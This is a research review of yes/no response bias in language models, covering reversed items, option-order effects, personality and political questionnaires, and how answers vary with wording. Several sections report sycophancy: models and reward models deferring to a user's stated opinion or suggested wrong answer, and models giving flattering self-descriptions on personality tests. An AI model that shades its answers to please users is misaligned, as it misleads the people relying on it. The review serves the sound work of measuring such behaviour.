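The labels in Braun's main table may be wrong. Braun writes that for the disagree question a "positive" is a no, but the numbers of positives in the appendix match the numbers of yeses in the main table, so either that definition or the main table's labels must be wrong. If the main table has yes and no swapped, the corrected net yes tendencies are 0, −40, +18, −55 and −20 points, which are much closer to Braun's conclusion.

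The accuracy figures in the appendix are evidence that the printed labels are correct. With those labels, the models answer the disagree question correctly more than half the time in 27 of the 35 combinations of model and English task, compared with only 8 if the labels are swapped. On the customer clauses, GPT-4o would be right 95 percent of the time with the printed labels and 5 percent of the time with the swapped ones. This is not proof, because a model that read "disagree" as "agree" would make the mistakes that the swapped labels imply. Braun has published the individual responses, so a recount could settle the question.

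### Yes to "do you disagree?"

If the printed labels are right, a positive net yes tendency could mean that a model leans toward yes in general, but it could also mean that the model fails to process the word "disagree". Splitting the English results by task helps to separate these explanations:

| Model | Definitions (1,337 texts) | Liability caps (1,246) | Other five tasks (811) |
|---|---|---|---|
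| Llama 3.1 8B | +32 | +10 | +7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +36 | +5 | +4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +50 | +11 | −1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +53 | +5 | +27 |
| GPT-4o | −8 | −10 | 0 |

The four models that lean toward yes do so mostly on the questions about definitions. A general tendency to answer yes should be more even across tasks, although it might be stronger where a model is uncertain.

Some models' answers about definitions also ran in the wrong direction. A model that answers "Do you disagree that the sentence is defining a term?" correctly should say yes more often when the sentence is not a definition. GPT-4o did, answering yes for 61 percent of the non-definitions and 19 percent of the definitions. Mistral answered yes for 67 percent of the non-definitions and 97 percent of the definitions, and Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma showed the same kind of reversal. These three models seem to have answered partly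 as if the question were "do you agree?" The failure depends on the task, since all three got the direction right on liability caps. Gemma, for example, answered yes to the disagree question for 93 percent of the clauses without a cap and 16 percent of those with one.

Llama 3.3 70B behaved differently. In the yes/no wording, it got 92 percent of the sentences right, answering yes for 95 percent of the definitions and only 12 percent of the other sentences. When asked whether it disagreed with the same sentences, it answered yes for 99 percent of the definitions and 98 percent of the rest. Someone who saw only the answers to the disagree question would call it a yea-sayer.

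Another possibility is that models tend to reject whatever claim the question contains. This is nay-saying in the sense of disagreeing, and it produces a no to "is it?" and a yes to "do you disagree?", so the two effects cancel out in the net yes tendency. Mistral's answers about liability caps fit this explanation. When a clause did contain a cap, Mistral denied it 64 percent of the time in the yes/no wording and said it disagreed 78 percent of the time in the "do you disagree?" wording. Its net yes tendency for the task is only 5 points.

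Braun's questions always state the same side, so they lack a control that states the opposite claim, such as "Do you agree that the sentence is not a definition?" A model that rejects every claim would answer no to both this question and the original, while a model that only has trouble with the word "disagree" would answer both correctly.

Research on other kinds of negation makes a processing failure plausible. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models simple inferences about likelihood, such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. They asked whether the conclusion was "incorrect" or "invalid", or used "not correct" or "not valid" instead. Average accuracy was 52 percent with the prefix and 34 percent with "not". Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 78 to 21 percent, and its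 yes rate rose from 10 to 66 percent.

Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that...?" is ambiguous, since people often use it to invite agreement. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect a reasonable reading of the question. "Do you disagree" does not have this ambiguity, so the result for "not" may not apply to Braun's wording. The result does show that changing one or two words can move a fairly recent model's yes rate by more than 50 points.

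### Questions with known answers

A researcher can also look for a yes/no tendency without reversed wordings, by asking pairs of questions where the correct answer to exactly one is yes. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, asked 16 open models questions such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" and "Does a trolley bask in the sun?" They also used a second set, in which each question followed a sentence describing the situation it was about. Each set had about 2,000 questions, and half of the correct answers were yes.

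Their measure of bias is the number of yeses minus the number of noes, divided by the number of questions. On such a balanced set, this equals the yes rate on true claims plus the yes rate on false claims, minus one. It is the net yes tendency with a false claim in place of the reversed item, and its advantage is that no question contains a "not" or a "disagree" that a model could misread.

The 16 models came from four families. Models in the same family leaned the same way on a given set of questions, but the direction changed between sets. When the models saw only the question, all four families leaned toward yes on questions of the iguana type, and three leaned toward no on questions about a described situation. Adding an instruction and two worked examples reduced the bias in three families and sometimes reversed its direction. Versions trained to follow instructions were less biased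 on average than the plain versions of the same models.

Bhatt and Ivanova investigated why people tend to say yes. One theory is that people default to yes because they hear it more often than no. If so, a language model should also favor yes because it learns from text, even though it has no interviewer to please. The models did not consistently favor either answer, which Bhatt and Ivanova take as a sign that human yea-saying is mainly social. This inference is a little hasty, because internet text may contain a different mix of yeses and noes from the speech a child hears.

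They also tried to remove the bias, using the probabilities that a model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word:

1. The generic correction measures these probabilities when the model has no question in front of it, and subtracts that preference (on a logarithmic scale) from its answer to every question. This worked badly. Depending on the questions and the prompt, it removed only about half of the average bias or pushed it past zero and out the other side.
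2. The specific correction measures the average gap between yes and no on 80 percent of the questions, then shifts the answers to the remaining 20 percent so that the gap would average zero. Repeating this five times covers every question. The average bias almost disappeared, and accuracy rose by 1 to 7 percent.

The generic correction's failure means that the tendency is mostly not a fixed preference for one word across all questions. The specific correction works because Bhatt and Ivanova knew that half the answers should be yes, but nobody knows the right proportion for a set of opinion questions. If a model sincerely favoured most of the policies in a questionnaire, the same correction would remove its opinions along with any bias. Researchers could safely apply it only to a questionnaire that also includes every item in reversed form.

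Hasan and colleagues used a similar measure and found that 15 of their 29 models leaned toward yes and 14 toward no. The most extreme scores came from two small models, a Qwen 3 model at +84 points and a Gemma 4 model at −66. Claude Opus 4.7 scored −25, GPT-5.4-mini −34 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 +10. Llama 3.1 8B, which leans 18 points toward yes on Braun's questions, scored +3.

### The order and labels of the options

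Many surveys of language models print the options as "A. Yes" and "B. No" and ask for a letter. A preference for the letter A then looks the same as a preference for yes. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), measured this effect in 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey on topics such as health insurance, income and military service. They presented each question's options in many orders, so that every answer appeared under every letter.

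A model that responds to content would choose A as often as any other letter when the order of the answer options is randomized. All the models deviated substantially from this, and the smaller ones often chose the same letter almost every time. Instruction tuning did not reduce the bias. The models still favored A when it was no longer listed first, so the bias came partly from the letter and not only from its position.

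Averaging over all orders of the answer options removes the effect of each option's letter. After this adjustment, these models' answers were close to an even split whatever the question, even when it was whether a person had given birth in the past 12 months, to which most Americans answer no. Across the whole questionnaire, the models' answers were on average no closer to the census figures than to an even split.

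A model that answers at random has a net yes tendency of zero, just as one with consistent opinions does. The two differ only in their yes rates for a statement and its opposite, which are far apart when a model has an opinion and near 50 percent when it answers at random.

Later experiments confirm that order and labels matter, though not for every model. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that moral judgements could change when "Case 1" and "Case 2" were relabelled "(A)" and "(B)". In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), changing only the order of the options produced a fourfold difference in one measure of bias for a Mistral model, and the direction of the effect varied between models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports mostly small order effects in newer models, but an effect of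 23 points for GPT-5-mini on yes/no questions.

### Approving and opposing in moral dilemmas

Moral dilemmas are closer to opinion surveys, because they have no agreed answer. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on such dilemmas and varied the wording of the question while keeping the action the same. They found that the models, unlike the people, tended to answer no, except for GPT-4o. In Braun's English data, however, GPT-4o is the only model with a net lean toward no, so the direction of a model's lean evidently depends on the questions.

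Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, examined this effect in ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 dilemmas and about 1.35 million separate requests. Huang treats a yes/no answer as a combination of a verdict (such as approval), a word and a position in the printed list of options. Asking both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" and calculating the net yes tendency shows that there is a bias, but not which of the three is responsible.

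To separate the effect of position from that of the word or the verdict, Huang reversed the printed order of "yes" and "no". The part of the tendency to favor one answer that changes sign with the order is due to position, and the rest is due to the word or the verdict. In another set of questions, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for the affirmative answer and which came first. A model that still prefers the affirmative answer affirms both that it approves of an action and that it opposes the same action. Huang calls this verdict attachment.

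| Model | Net yes tendency, "yes" printed first | Part due to word or verdict | Part due to position | Verdict attachment with neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −91 | −70 | −21 | +4 (not significant) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −74 | −40 | −33 | +3 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −8 (not significant) | −3 (not significant) | −5 | +42 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" almost every time, whether the question was about approving or opposing. Some of its answers, like those of Haiku 4.5, were unusable. In a yes/no survey it would look like an almost perfect nay-sayer. But it showed no significant preference between affirming and denying when it could answer with letters, so it was avoiding the word "yes" and a particular position on the page.

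GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no lean when answering yes or no, so it would pass an ordinary test with reversed items. When answering with letters, it leaned strongly toward affirming whatever the question asked, and the result held with other pairs of labels. This is the closest thing to human acquiescence in these experiments. A tendency to affirm and an aversion to the word "yes" may cancel each other out in the yes/no version, but switching from words to letters may also change how the model answers. Huang warns against calling the effect sycophancy, or flattery of the user, because the user expresses no view in these questions.

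Reasoning before answering reduced the largest effects. The net yes tendency moved toward zero by 70 points for Sonnet 4.5 and by 31 for Haiku 4.5. In GPT-5.6-Luna, reasoning left the net yes tendency at about −8 but cut verdict attachment from 42 to 22 points. Reasoning had irregular effects in other models, which often skipped it at low reasoning settings.

Huang also asked each model to rate how acceptable each course of action was, which measured its opinion without yes/no questions. The yes/no tendency was strongest in dilemmas where a model rated the two courses about equally, and it largely disappeared where the model had a firm preference. This fits the shift account of acquiescence better than the mixture account, which predicts the same effect in every dilemma.

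The size of the tendency therefore depends on the choice of questions as well as on the model. GPT-5.4-mini, without reasoning, had a small tendency even though it was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, so it seems resistant to the wording. Gemini 3 Flash also looked unbiased, but it was close to undecided on only three, and Huang's estimates suggest it would be easy to sway on harder questions. A questionnaire full of issues on which a model has firm views would miss that susceptibility.

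Letting the models answer in their own words avoided the problem. Another model classified each answer as favouring one course, the other or neither. About 97.5 percent of the answers favoured one side, and Huang's two classifier models agreed 99.3 percent of the time. The resulting opinions correlated at about 0.87 with the ratings, and equally well with an average over the balanced yes/no questions. So even models with a large yes/no tendency have fairly consistent opinions on these dilemmas.

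### "Right?" and "maybe?"

Words that express how sure the user is can matter as much as reversals. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models for advice on 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Parikh asked about each option in turn, so a model's own taste in names cancels out. These are the average yes rates:

| Question | Neutral | With "right?" | With "maybe?" |
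|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Luna and Willow can't both be the better choice, so a model that consistently picks one of them would have an average yes rate of 50 percent in the first two rows. The neutral question in the first row gets 48 percent, a net yes tendency of −4 points. Mentioning Willow beforehand lowers that tendency to −38 points. Some of those noes are probably refusals to rank two matters of taste, and Parikh notes that the data can't distinguish a no from a refusal. In the last row, answering yes to both names can be sincere, because both may be good enough.

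Almost every model said yes more often to "maybe?" than to "right?" in all three forms of the question. Part of the gap comes from meaning, since a model can consistently accept both that Luna might be better and that Willow might be. This explanation applies less to "Should I go with Luna?", where the gap was smaller but still 21 points.

The effect of "right?" depends on which neutral question it is compared with. Compared with "Is Luna the better choice?", "right?" significantly lowered agreement in 35 models and raised it in 8. Compared with "Should I go with Luna?", it lowered agreement in 81 and raised it in none. When Parikh added "right?" to the first question, older models tended to agree more and newer ones less. Much of the older models' extra agreement disappeared when Parikh replaced yes and no with letters, so part of it was a tendency to use the word "yes".

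Differences between models were more stable across question forms than the direction of the effect. Models whose agreement fell most after "right?" in one form of the question also tended to show the largest falls in the others. The correlation was 0.79 between the two "better choice" forms and 0.56 between the plain "better choice" form and "Should I go with Luna?" Both are much higher than the 0.16 that Krosnick reported for people's acquiescence on different sets of yes/no questions. However, the comparison favors the models because Parikh used the same 20 decisions every time and changed only the wording around them.

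## Questionnaire studies of language models and the role of agreeableness

Many researchers give language models the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's personalities, values or politics. These questions have no correct answers, so nobody can check a model's yes against the truth. Some answers also make the respondent look good, which is a reason for saying yes that hardly arises with questions about legal clauses or cat names.

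### Personality tests that models recognise

Psychologists call the habit of giving flattering answers about oneself social desirability bias. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, looked for it with a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five, the five traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality. People tend to value high scores on four of these traits and a low score on the fifth, neuroticism. The researchers gave the items to models in batches of different sizes and started a new conversation for each batch. A model that saw one item at a time had little sign that it was taking a test, while a model that saw twenty had plenty. These are GPT-4's average scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

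| Trait | One item at a time | Twenty items at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

All five scores moved in the flattering direction, by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. When the models were shown ten items at a time, the shift was 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 correctly identified them as part of a personality test more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a test had about the same effect as showing it five items at once.

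Part of this shift could arise because models agree more readily as the number of items grows. To test this, Salecha and colleagues wrote one version of the questionnaire in which agreement always raised the trait score and another in which it always lowered it. The shift was 0.76 points in the first version and 0.37 points, or 0.54 human standard deviations, in the second. Acquiescence can't explain the whole shift, because a respondent who only became more inclined to agree would look less conscientious on the reversed version, not more.

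Acquiescence may not even explain the difference between the two versions. The standard questionnaire mixes both kinds of item, so if acquiescence caused the difference, the questionnaire's shift should lie between 0.37 and 0.76 points, but it was about 0.8. The negations in the reversed version may have weakened the effect in some other way.

The experiment measures change, so it can't detect a yes tendency that is equally strong with one item and with twenty. Detecting that requires directly comparing answers to regular and reversed items.

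### Agreeing with an item and its reversal

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, compared three models with about a million people who had taken a 50-item Big Five test online. Their measure, agree bias, is 0 for someone who answers by content and 4 for someone who strongly agrees with everything. The human average was close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89 percent of the people, which would be high but not extraordinary for a person. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5, often agreeing both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. Dividing agree bias by four gives a net yes tendency of 15 points for GPT-4 and 38 for the other two.

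Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, studied 56 models, including ten proprietary ones such as Claude and GPT-5.4. They use the same logic as the factor models of human response style, but compare each respondent's average raw answers to regular and reversed items. Across respondents, the two averages will be negatively correlated if respondents differ mainly in their traits, and positively correlated if they differ mainly in bias.

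Among 20,993 people who took a 300-item Big Five test, the correlation between the two averages was between −0.69 and −0.82, depending on the trait. Among the models it was between +0.61 and +0.81. Under the assumptions of Meyer and colleagues, the share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation, which gives 81 to 90 percent for the models and 9 to 16 percent for people. Leaving out the reversed items that contain a negation hardly changed the correlations, so the models weren't just overlooking the word "not".

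These percentages describe differences between models, not the make-up of any one model's answers. If all 56 models had the same consistent personality, only bias would distinguish them, and its share would be 100 percent. But the models' estimated traits were also close to the middle of the scale, as are GPT-4's scores in the first column of the table above. In both cases the researchers asked each item in a new conversation, which removes the clues that prompt a flattering self-description.

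Some models were biased toward agreement and others toward disagreement. Meyer and colleagues take this as evidence that sycophancy is not the cause, since a general effect of training models to please people should push them all toward yes. The result is evidence against a yes tendency that all models share, but different developers' training could still push their models in different directions. The study included only models trained to please people.

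A response bias can also make a questionnaire look more reliable than it is. Psychologists often judge a scale by Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer its items. Values above about 0.7 usually count as adequate. The models' answers had an alpha of 0.85 to 0.96 on scales with few or no reversed items, but about zero on balanced scales.

### Political statements and forced answers

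Another problem is that many models decline to answer political questionnaires. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz with 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". It offers four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral one. When the models were not pressed to choose an option, four never gave a usable answer, and the most compliant gave one for 76 percent of the statements. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, 95 included a disclaimer that the model could not express an opinion.

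The researchers then pressed two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, to pick an option, and varied the question slightly. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers like these on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14.

When the same models had to write a short text taking a side, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements and Mistral on 23. Neither model switched in the other direction on any statement. Acquiescence in the multiple-choice version would produce this pattern, but so would a habit of writing critical essays, and 79 percent of the texts in a hand-checked sample disagreed with the statement. The experiment did not include reversed statements, which could have separated these explanations.

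According to Röttger and colleagues, an earlier study by Hartmann and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 remained left-wing and libertarian when the test's statements were negated, but moved considerably closer to the centre. This looks like a real leaning whose apparent strength depends on the wording, so a test can give the right direction even if its exact scores mean little. The result also fits *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), which defends the test by citing evidence that models lean in the same direction on many different political tests.

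The order of the options also affects models' answers. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey in 12 versions, 25 times each. All nine chose the same option more often when it came last than when it came first. The increase was 5 to 189 percent for eight models and more than twentyfold for Llama 3.1 8B. On an agree/disagree scale, a model that favours the last option looks like a yea-sayer if "strongly agree" comes last and like a nay-sayer if it comes first. This could be one reason the models of Meyer and colleagues leaned in both directions.

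### Four sources of a yes

A model may answer yes to a question about itself or about politics for at least four reasons: it expresses the same view under any wording, it describes itself in a flattering way, it goes along with what the user seems to believe (sycophancy), or it favours the word "yes". This table lists the answers expected under each, based on the definitions and not on experimental results.

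| Source of the yes | The item is reversed | The prompt shows the user's opinion | Letters replace "yes" and "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A view that survives rewording | Answer changes to no | No effect | Same view |
| Desirable self-image | Answer changes to no, if one side is more flattering | Little effect, unless the opinion reveals what looks good | Same view |
| Sycophancy | Answer changes to no, if the user's opinion stays the same | Answer follows the user | Still follows the user |
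| Default to the word "yes" | Answer stays yes | No effect | The lean disappears, or a preference for a letter replaces it |

Reversed items reliably identify only the last of these. An answer that changes correctly with the wording may still flatter the model or the user. To distinguish a flattering self-description from a substantive view, a researcher can vary whether the model can recognise the test, as Salecha and colleagues did, or use items where neither answer looks better.

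Sycophancy can also look like acquiescence. A question that begins "Wouldn't you agree that" suggests what the user thinks, so if both wordings begin that way, a sycophantic model will say yes to both. Replacing the answer words with letters helps tell the two apart, because deference to the user should survive the change. In Huang's experiment, however, GPT-5.6-Luna tended to affirm whatever the question asked, even when it answered in letters and no user had expressed a view. This pattern does not match any row of the table.

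The clearest evidence that some models favour one answer word comes from a task with correct answers. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether it was wise to use a particular tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Most models said yes less often than they should have. The researchers then asked 16 of the models whether using the tool was a mistake. A model that favours the word "no" will reject the tool under the first wording and accept it under the second, while a cautious model will reject it under both. In four models, a preference for "no" explained almost all of the apparent caution. The other twelve remained cautious under both wordings. Reversed wordings can also reveal a preference for a word in opinion items, but without correct answers a researcher can't tell caution from disagreement.

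### When the user has an opinion

Parikh tested the effect of a user's opinion by adding a sentence to the question about the cat's name, so that it read "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" This raised agreement in 105 of 106 models, by 24 points on average. A constant preference for the word "yes" can't explain the increase, since it would affect the plain question equally.

How often a model agrees with a user's opinion depends heavily on how the user expresses it. Compared with the plain question, GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?", but 48 points more often when the user had settled on Luna. A researcher who used only "right?" would conclude that this model resists its users' opinions. Reluctance to reopen a settled decision probably doesn't explain the difference, because in a smaller test where the user was only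 "leaning toward" a name, 15 of the 17 models that resisted "right?" still agreed at least as often as with the plain question.

Some of this agreement is reasonable. If someone likes the name Luna, that is a reason to call their cat Luna. Such agreement would be harder to defend on a factual question. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes research in which models shifted toward users' stated political views and changed their positions under repeated pressure.

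Even then, the user may not be the cause, because a model might move toward any claim in its prompt, whoever makes it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tests this directly with four recent models, including Claude Opus 5. It attributes a wrong answer to the user in some prompts and to an outside source in others, includes prompts where the two disagree, and varies whether the user will see the model's reply. If a model defers to the user, the user's claims should sway it more than the source's, and this effect should shrink when the user can't see the reply. If neither happens, the model is too easily swayed but isn't deferring to the user in particular.

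### Does training on approval raise agreement?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then train it further to be a helpful assistant. This later training often includes examples of good answers to imitate and comparisons that reward the answers preferred by people, or by models standing in for people. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable*, Salecha and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences caused the flattering self-descriptions, but their experiments did not compare models before and after such training.

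Parikh's experiments did, for four open models whose developers have published intermediate versions. The table shows how many points the sentence "I've settled on Luna" added to agreement at each stage:

| Model | Base model | After imitating examples | After training on preferred answers | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | +19 | +19 | +42 | +36 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −1 | +13 | +18 | +18 |
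| Tulu 3 8B | +2 | +20 | +24 | +24 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | +17 | – | – | +31 |

The effect grew in all four models, by 14 to 22 points. Training on preferred answers accounts for the whole increase in the largest OLMo model. In OLMo 3 7B and Tulu 3 8B, most of the increase came earlier, when the models learned to imitate examples, so training on preferred answers can't be the only cause. Two of the base models already agreed more with a user who had made a choice, perhaps because people in ordinary text often agree with choices others have made. The estimates are rough, with margins of error of about 5 to 14 points on either side.

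The scores used to train assistants can favour agreement. Many developers train a separate reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where they had preferred the correct answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models switched to it in 12 to 87 percent of cases, depending on the model and the questions. An assistant trained on such scores would often score higher by agreeing with a mistaken user. The researchers tried to remove the part of each reward model's internal activity that distinguishes agreement from disagreement. This reduced the rate of switching from 37 to 16 percent in one case but raised it from 76 to 89 percent in another.

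Training models to be friendly may have a similar effect. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

The evidence links training on human feedback or instructions more to deference toward a user than to a tendency to say yes when the user has no opinion. In Tjuatja and colleagues' experiment with suggestive questions, as Hasan and colleagues summarise it, training on human feedback made models less sensitive to the changes in wording that bias people's answers. Bhatt and Ivanova likewise found a smaller average bias in models trained to follow instructions.

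Training can also reduce some kinds of agreement. Parikh notes that OpenAI documented a training signal against sycophancy after it withdrew an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o in April 2025. Many recent GPT and Claude models resist "right?", while none of the four open models in the table resisted it at any stage. But those same recent models defer to a user who has settled on a name, so their training may have taught them to resist a particular phrase.

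Dong and colleagues altered four models' internal activity to make them more likely to approve of using a tool, then trained the original models to imitate the altered versions. The trained models approved more often, but their ability to tell when a tool would help did not change significantly. A developer could therefore make a model more or less agreeable without meaning to, and tests of the model's knowledge might not reveal the change.

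### A nuisance or a trait

A tendency to agree is a nuisance for researchers who want to know what a model's answers imply about taxes or traffic. Meyer and colleagues argue that it makes existing personality profiles of models meaningless, since anyone can produce a different profile by changing the proportions of regular and reversed items. They recommend fully balanced questionnaires or a statistical model that separates bias from trait. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias, adds questions that models answer in their own words, partly because acquiescence may affect answers on agree/disagree scales.

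People who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents have the same reason to remove it, but simple remedies may fail. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and asked them to answer 68 items as those employees would. A simple classifier could almost always tell the models' answers from the employees'. Neither telling the models to avoid bias nor showing them examples of real answers closed the gap.

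Others treat a model's way of answering as a property worth measuring. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* reviews studies in which different models gave different but reproducible answers to personality tests. A reproducible bias can also produce such answers, though. Meyer and colleagues found that each model's bias was fairly stable in direction and size, especially within the same type of questionnaire. When Parikh repeated part of the experiment on 91 models, the models' ranking by their reaction to "right?" correlated at 0.93 with the first ranking. Such tendencies are stable enough to count as traits of some kind by the ordinary standards of psychology.

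A model's agreeableness can also matter outside questionnaires. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people became more certain and more extreme in their views after talking to agreeable models, yet trusted those models more and considered them less biased. Correcting a model's answers for agreeableness would remove what researchers studying these effects want to measure. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* adds that not all agreeableness is a fault. Changing one's judgement to suit the user is widely seen as bad, but whether praise and validation are bad depends on the situation.

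It remains doubtful whether a personality questionnaire measures this tendency. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) presents a method for checking such tests, in which a model takes two personality tests 1,250 times under varied descriptions of who it is supposed to be. Consistent scores may show how well the model plays a role rather than how it behaves by default.

Comparing two studies also suggests that agreeableness scores predict yea-saying poorly. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports average agreeableness scores of 4.24 for GPT-3.5 and 4.27 for both GPT-4o and GPT-5, all well above a human average of 3.66. In Parikh's experiment, the same three models said yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" and similar plain questions 91, 79 and 63 percent of the time. These rates imply net yes tendencies of 82, 58 and 26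 points, a drop of more than two thirds from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, while the agreeableness score barely changed.

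## Applying the class model to language model answers

No published study appears to have sorted language models' survey answers into classes of yea-sayers, nay-sayers and respondents who answer by content. The formulas would be easy to apply, but they estimate the share of respondents in each class, and it is unclear what counts as a respondent when language models answer the survey.

In a human survey, the respondent is a person who brings the same habits to every question. Meyer and colleagues treated each of their 56 models as one respondent, but they describe what counts as a "model individual" as an open question. There are at least five candidates:

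| Respondent | What "20 percent yea-sayers" would mean | What links one answer to the next |
|---|---|---|
| A model | A fifth of the models say yes to everything | The model itself, until its developer changes it |
| A call (one sampled answer in a new conversation) | A fifth of the answers are automatic yeses | Nothing |
| A conversation | The model says yes throughout a fifth of its conversations | The earlier answers, which the model can read |
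| A persona (a description of a person for the model to play) | A fifth of the simulated people say yes to everything | The description in the prompt |
| A prompt wording | A fifth of the phrasings draw a yes on any topic | The phrasing |

If wordings were treated as respondents, each row of the data would be a phrasing, such as "Is it true that" or "Would you agree that", and each column would be a topic. A yea-sayer class would then be a set of leading phrasings. Identifying that set could help someone who writes questionnaires, but it would mostly describe the prompts, not the model.

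### Separate calls

Suppose a model says yes to an item in 80 percent of calls and to its reversal in 50 percent. Each call starts a new conversation, so the answers are independent. A researcher who wants pairs of answers might match the first call about the item with the first call about the reversal, and so on. The expected results are:

| Pair of answers | Calculation | Share of pairs | How the item-pair formula reads it |
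|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.8 × 0.5 | 40% | Yea-sayers |
| No to both | 0.2 × 0.5 | 10% | Nay-sayers |
| Yes to the item only | 0.8 × 0.5 | 40% | Supporters |
| Yes to the reversal only | 0.2 × 0.5 | 10% | Opponents |

The formula gives 40 percent yea-sayers and 10 percent nay-sayers, although one model with fixed probabilities produced every answer. If a model answered each question by a coin toss, the formula would give 25 percent of each.

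The matching is also arbitrary, since nothing connects the two calls in a pair. The researcher could renumber the calls and get any share of yea-sayers from 30 to 50 percent from the same answers. The share of nay-sayers would always be 30 percentage points lower. Only this difference is informative, and it equals the net yes tendency (80 + 50 − 100).

The error comes from assuming that only yea-sayers say yes to both questions. More calls would only make the estimate of the meaningless 40 percent more precise. Adding a second topic with the same yes rates would reveal the error. If 40 percent of the pairs really came from yea-sayers, 40 percent of the sets of four answers would be yes throughout, but independent calls would give 16 percent. A latent class model that estimated every answer probability freely would also find only one class, because the answers would have no correlation for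 further classes to explain.

Many researchers avoid random variation by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. The model then always gives its most likely answer. In the example, it would always say yes to the item, and its answer to the reversal would depend on whether yes or no was slightly more likely. The same model could therefore look like a perfect yea-sayer or a perfectly consistent supporter.

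Even at higher temperatures, answers often vary little. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked models for yes/no judgements ten times each at a temperature of one, and in a pilot 95.9 percent of the answers matched the majority answer for their question. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, found that the probabilities a small Qwen model gave to possible answers were close to zero or one for 17 of 18 pairs of questions. Repeated calls to such a model are more like repeated answers from one person than answers from different people.

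### Both questions in one conversation

Asking an item and its reversal in the same conversation produces real pairs of answers. *QSTN* (2025), software for giving questionnaires to models, offers this as one of three options, alongside a new conversation for each question and a single prompt with all the questions. *SCBO* (2026) argues for putting related questions together when simulating survey respondents, because people's answers to such questions are correlated and answers from separate prompts can't influence one another.

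But the link may have nothing to do with a respondent's type. Kang analyses a simple mechanism in which the second answer sometimes just repeats the first. Suppose the model from the example does this 30 percent of the time and otherwise answers as it would in a new conversation:

| | Item asked first | Reversal asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 52% | 43% |
| No to both | 13% | 22% |
| Different answers | 35% | 35% |
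| Net yes tendency | +39 points | +21 points |

The item-pair formula now gives 52 or 43 percent yea-sayers, depending on the order, although there are still none. The net yes tendency also differs from the 30 points found in separate calls. Averaging it over the two orders gives 30 again, but only because the repetition in this example is equally strong in both orders and after either answer.

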